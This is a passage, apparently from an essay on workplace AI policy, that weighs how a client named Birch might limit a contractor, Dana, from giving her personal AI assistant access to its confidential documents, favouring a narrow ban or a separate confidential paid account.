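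The most defensible ban is therefore narrow. Birch would forbid personal assistants from receiving its documents and messages, supply an approved assistant for that work, and let Dana's own assistant see only the times she is busy. A client too small to supply an assistant has a harder choice, because a ban would leave Dana doing its work by hand while her other clients' work gets faster. It might reasonably let her use a separate paid account only for its work, if the provider agrees in its terms to keep her conversations confidential and not train on them.
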